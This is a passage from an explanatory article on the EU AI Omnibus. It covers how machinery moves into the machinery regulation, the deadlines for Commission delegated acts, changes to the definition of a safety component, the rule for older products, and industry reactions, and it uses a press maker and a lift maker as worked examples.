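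| Quality management, monitoring and incident reporting | No duty to add them | No duty to add them | The Commission must add them |
| Deadline for the Commission | None | None needed for Articles 8 to 15 | 2 August 2028 |
| May the rules be stricter than the AI Act? | Yes | No | The law does not forbid it, but protection must be "consistent" |
| Employers' duties under Article 26 | No | No | No |

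The July law covers more of the AI Act than Parliament's text did, but it leaves the Commission to decide what "relevant" and "reflected" mean. To reflect Article 10, for example, the Commission could copy the article's detailed rules on training data or write one sentence requiring representative images. A single sentence would be hard to defend as consistent protection, but a manufacturer can't be sure of the outcome until it sees a draft.

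The choice of annex is also awkward, because Annex III of the machinery regulation contains requirements for designing and building machines, such as guards and stop buttons. Articles 10 and 15 fit there fairly well, but a duty to report an accident within 15 days does not, because it concerns what the company does long after it has built the machine. The Commission will have to find a way to include companies' duties in a list of requirements for machines.

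### If the Commission is late

The transfer itself takes little protection away from workers before August 2028. The AI Act's duties for products had not started when the law changed, and lawmakers postponed them by a year for all products, whether or not they stayed in Section A, so people who work at presses wait as long for AI-specific protection as people who use lifts.

The law sets a date for the delegated acts but has no fallback if the Commission misses it. The press maker would then have to meet machinery law's own rules on software, but it would not have to check its training images for bias or run a monitoring plan. Parliament's March text, which the ten states opposed, would have avoided most of this gap because it made Articles 8 to 15 part of machinery law without waiting for the Commission.

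Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another two. To be certain of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the text by early April 2028. If either rejected it, the Commission would have to start again with very little time left. Manufacturers need the text much earlier than April, since they cannot redesign a camera and collect new training images in four months.

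The Commission's record on the AI Act gives some reason for concern. The Act required it to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it released only a draft, in May. The machinery rules are a smaller task, though, because the requirements they must reflect already exist.

EUROGIP was right to warn in August that the effect would depend on the Commission. Even a prompt and thorough delegated act might not restore the employer's duty to tell workers about high-risk AI, in which case workplace law or collective agreements would have to impose it.

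### The rules for everything else

The laws on medical devices, toys, lifts, radio equipment and the other products covered by Section A stay there. Manufacturers of these products will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties directly, starting on 2 August 2028, but lawmakers changed some of the rules that decide what these duties are and which products they cover.

#### Overlaps with sectoral law

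The Presidency's mechanism for limiting AI Act duties that a Section A law already covers became Article 2(13). The April draft of the mechanism applied only to Articles 9 to 15, but the final version also applies to Articles 17 to 25, which include quality management and importers' duties. The final version also requires the Commission to act by 2 August 2027, whereas the draft only allowed it to act.

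The maker of the tumour detector could benefit, because medical device law already requires a full quality system. The Commission might decide that this system covers most of Article 17, but not the procedures for data. A lift maker is less likely to benefit, because lift law does not mention software.

Under the law, the Commission will do this through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can veto within three months, or six if they extend the period. This gives Parliament a say it lacked in the April draft. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commission will use implementing acts, but that was the Presidency's plan.

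The Commission told the Council in June that it was "deeply concerned" about the deadline. It feared that a fixed date would turn the mechanism into a "one-time exercise". But under the law, the power lasts for five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so the Commission can probably use it again after August 2027.

The Commission also objected to the 1 August 2027 deadline for guidelines on combining the two sets of rules, arguing that it would be hard to write reliable guidance a full year before the duties start. But manufacturers need that year, because guidance issued when the duties start would come too late to influence a product's design. The Commission's complaint about the sequence is better, because the guidelines are due one day before the delegated acts on overlaps, and it can hardly explain how the laws fit together before deciding which duties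 to limit.

The Commission must also ask the European standards bodies to write standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and sectoral law together. These resemble the "bridge standards" that Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had proposed. The request covers both sections of Annex I, so machine builders may benefit too.

#### Which AI counts as a safety component

Lawmakers kept both parts of the basic definition and added three paragraphs to Article 6:

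- AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of things such as convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control is not a safety component.
- It is one after all if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- If a product needs an outside check solely because of other risks, such as radio interference, that check does not make its AI high-risk.

The second paragraph fixes the main flaw in the Presidency's optional draft, which had left it unclear whether the fuel-saving flame software was a safety component. The software now clearly is one, regardless of what its maker intended.

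The repair does not cover danger to property. Suppose a lift maker uses AI only to save electricity, and a fault could ruin the motor but injure nobody. The danger to property could have made the software a safety component under the old definition, but it probably is not one under the new paragraphs, because the exception mentions only health and safety. This limit is reasonable in a law about dangerous AI, though the definition in Article 3 still mentions property, which will confuse some readers.

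Parliament wanted AI to count as high-risk only if it was "necessary to ensure" a product's compliance, but it did not get this condition. An AI camera on a machine press therefore remains high-risk even if the press also has a light curtain that satisfies the law on its own.

#### Inspections and older products

Manufacturers who could check their own products under sectoral law keep that option, but it still depends on standards or Commission specifications for the AI requirements. Until these exist, manufacturers will often have to hire an inspector.

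Lawmakers also tried to ease the shortage of inspectors. Bodies already cleared to check the AI in Section A products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for full authorisation under the AI Act. Authorities will then have about six months to process applications filed near the deadline before the duties begin.

Under the most generous rule, a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a lift controller or tumour detector before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This spares companies from recertifying products that work well. It also rewards them for launching before the deadline and leaving the design alone, even when a significant change would make the product safer. Unsafe products remain subject to sectoral law, but a tumour detector trained on poor data could stay on sale for years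 without anyone examining that data under the AI Act.

### What the press maker has to do

The press maker now follows a different route from a lift maker whose doors use the same kind of AI:

| Period or date | Press with a hand-detecting camera | Lift with AI that controls the doors |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 machinery directive | Lift law |
| From 20 January 2027 | The new machinery regulation, with its rules on software and machine learning | Lift law |
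| August 2027 | No special guidelines due | Guidelines and decisions on overlaps due |
| From 2 August 2028 | AI requirements in machinery law, if the Commission is on time | The AI Act's duties, unless the Commission has limited them |

In December 2026 the press maker's most urgent task is to comply with the machinery regulation, which applies to presses sold from 20 January 2027. The maker needs an outside body to examine the camera, assuming the camera counts as self-evolving. It also has to protect the safety software against tampering and make sure the press records the required data on safety decisions and software changes.

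Technical standards for the new regulation are incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to also consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability. Under this advice, the camera's maker should not rely on an old standard for light curtains if researchers have since shown that image recognition fails in ways a light curtain does not.

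The maker would also be unwise to ignore the AI Act until 2028. A press it designs in 2027 may be on sale for ten years, and the Commission's rules must cover training data, logs and human oversight in some form. Recording where the training images came from is easier while engineers are collecting them than afterwards. The maker can already start working to EN 18286, the quality management standard. Once the new requirements exist, AI Act standards will count under machinery law until it has its own.

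The press maker may also be able to test the camera in a working factory before putting it on the market. A new Article 60a lets member states allow such tests for Section B products, under a plan the company agrees with the authorities. Member states don't have to allow them, so the option depends on where the factory is.

From August 2028, the maker should face roughly the duties it would have had under the AI Act, set out in one law with one set of definitions. However, the AI Act's fines will not apply, because its provision on fines does not cover Section B products. National penalties under machinery law will apply instead, and these can vary by country.

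It is also unclear whether presses will benefit from the rule on older products. That rule suspends duties under the AI Act, but the press maker's duties will come from machinery law. Under EU product law, each press normally has to meet the requirements in force when the maker first supplies it. Unless the Commission provides otherwise, a press maker might have to update a camera in August 2028 while the lift maker keeps selling an old model.

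### Reactions

Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that businesses unanimously welcomed the later deadlines, but industry associations wanted more changes for industrial AI. DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a "major win for Europe's manufacturers", who it said would no longer face a double conformity assessment. That claim was too broad, because manufacturers of lifts, radio equipment and pressure vessels remain under both laws. The €600,000 saving it announced is also doubtful for machine builders, because most of the AI Act's requirements will return through machinery law in 2028 and meeting them will cost much the same.

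The German machine builders' association, the VDMA, had warned against a "halfway solution" before the deal. It got the move to Section B that it wanted, but with nearly all the requirements it had hoped to avoid. For at least part of the time until August 2028, its members will have to plan products without knowing exactly what those requirements are.

*EU legislators reach agreement on AI digital omnibus regulation*, a summary by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that the Council's resistance to a broad exemption echoed civil society concerns that sectoral laws do not adequately address AI risks. The deal met that concern for eleven of the twelve kinds of product. Table.Media reported that consumer advocates still feared weaker protection. Toys, the most obvious consumer example, stay under the AI Act, but machinery law also covers consumer products such as robot lawnmowers. Parents of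 small children may care as much about whether a lawnmower can recognise a hand as press operators do about their machines.

Medical technology companies were the most disappointed part of industry. DIGITALEUROPE said that 95% of them were small or growing firms, and that they still faced overlapping duties even though the Commission had proposed a remedy in December. The Commission told the Council in June that the deal "does not affect" that proposal, so the remedy could still be adopted.
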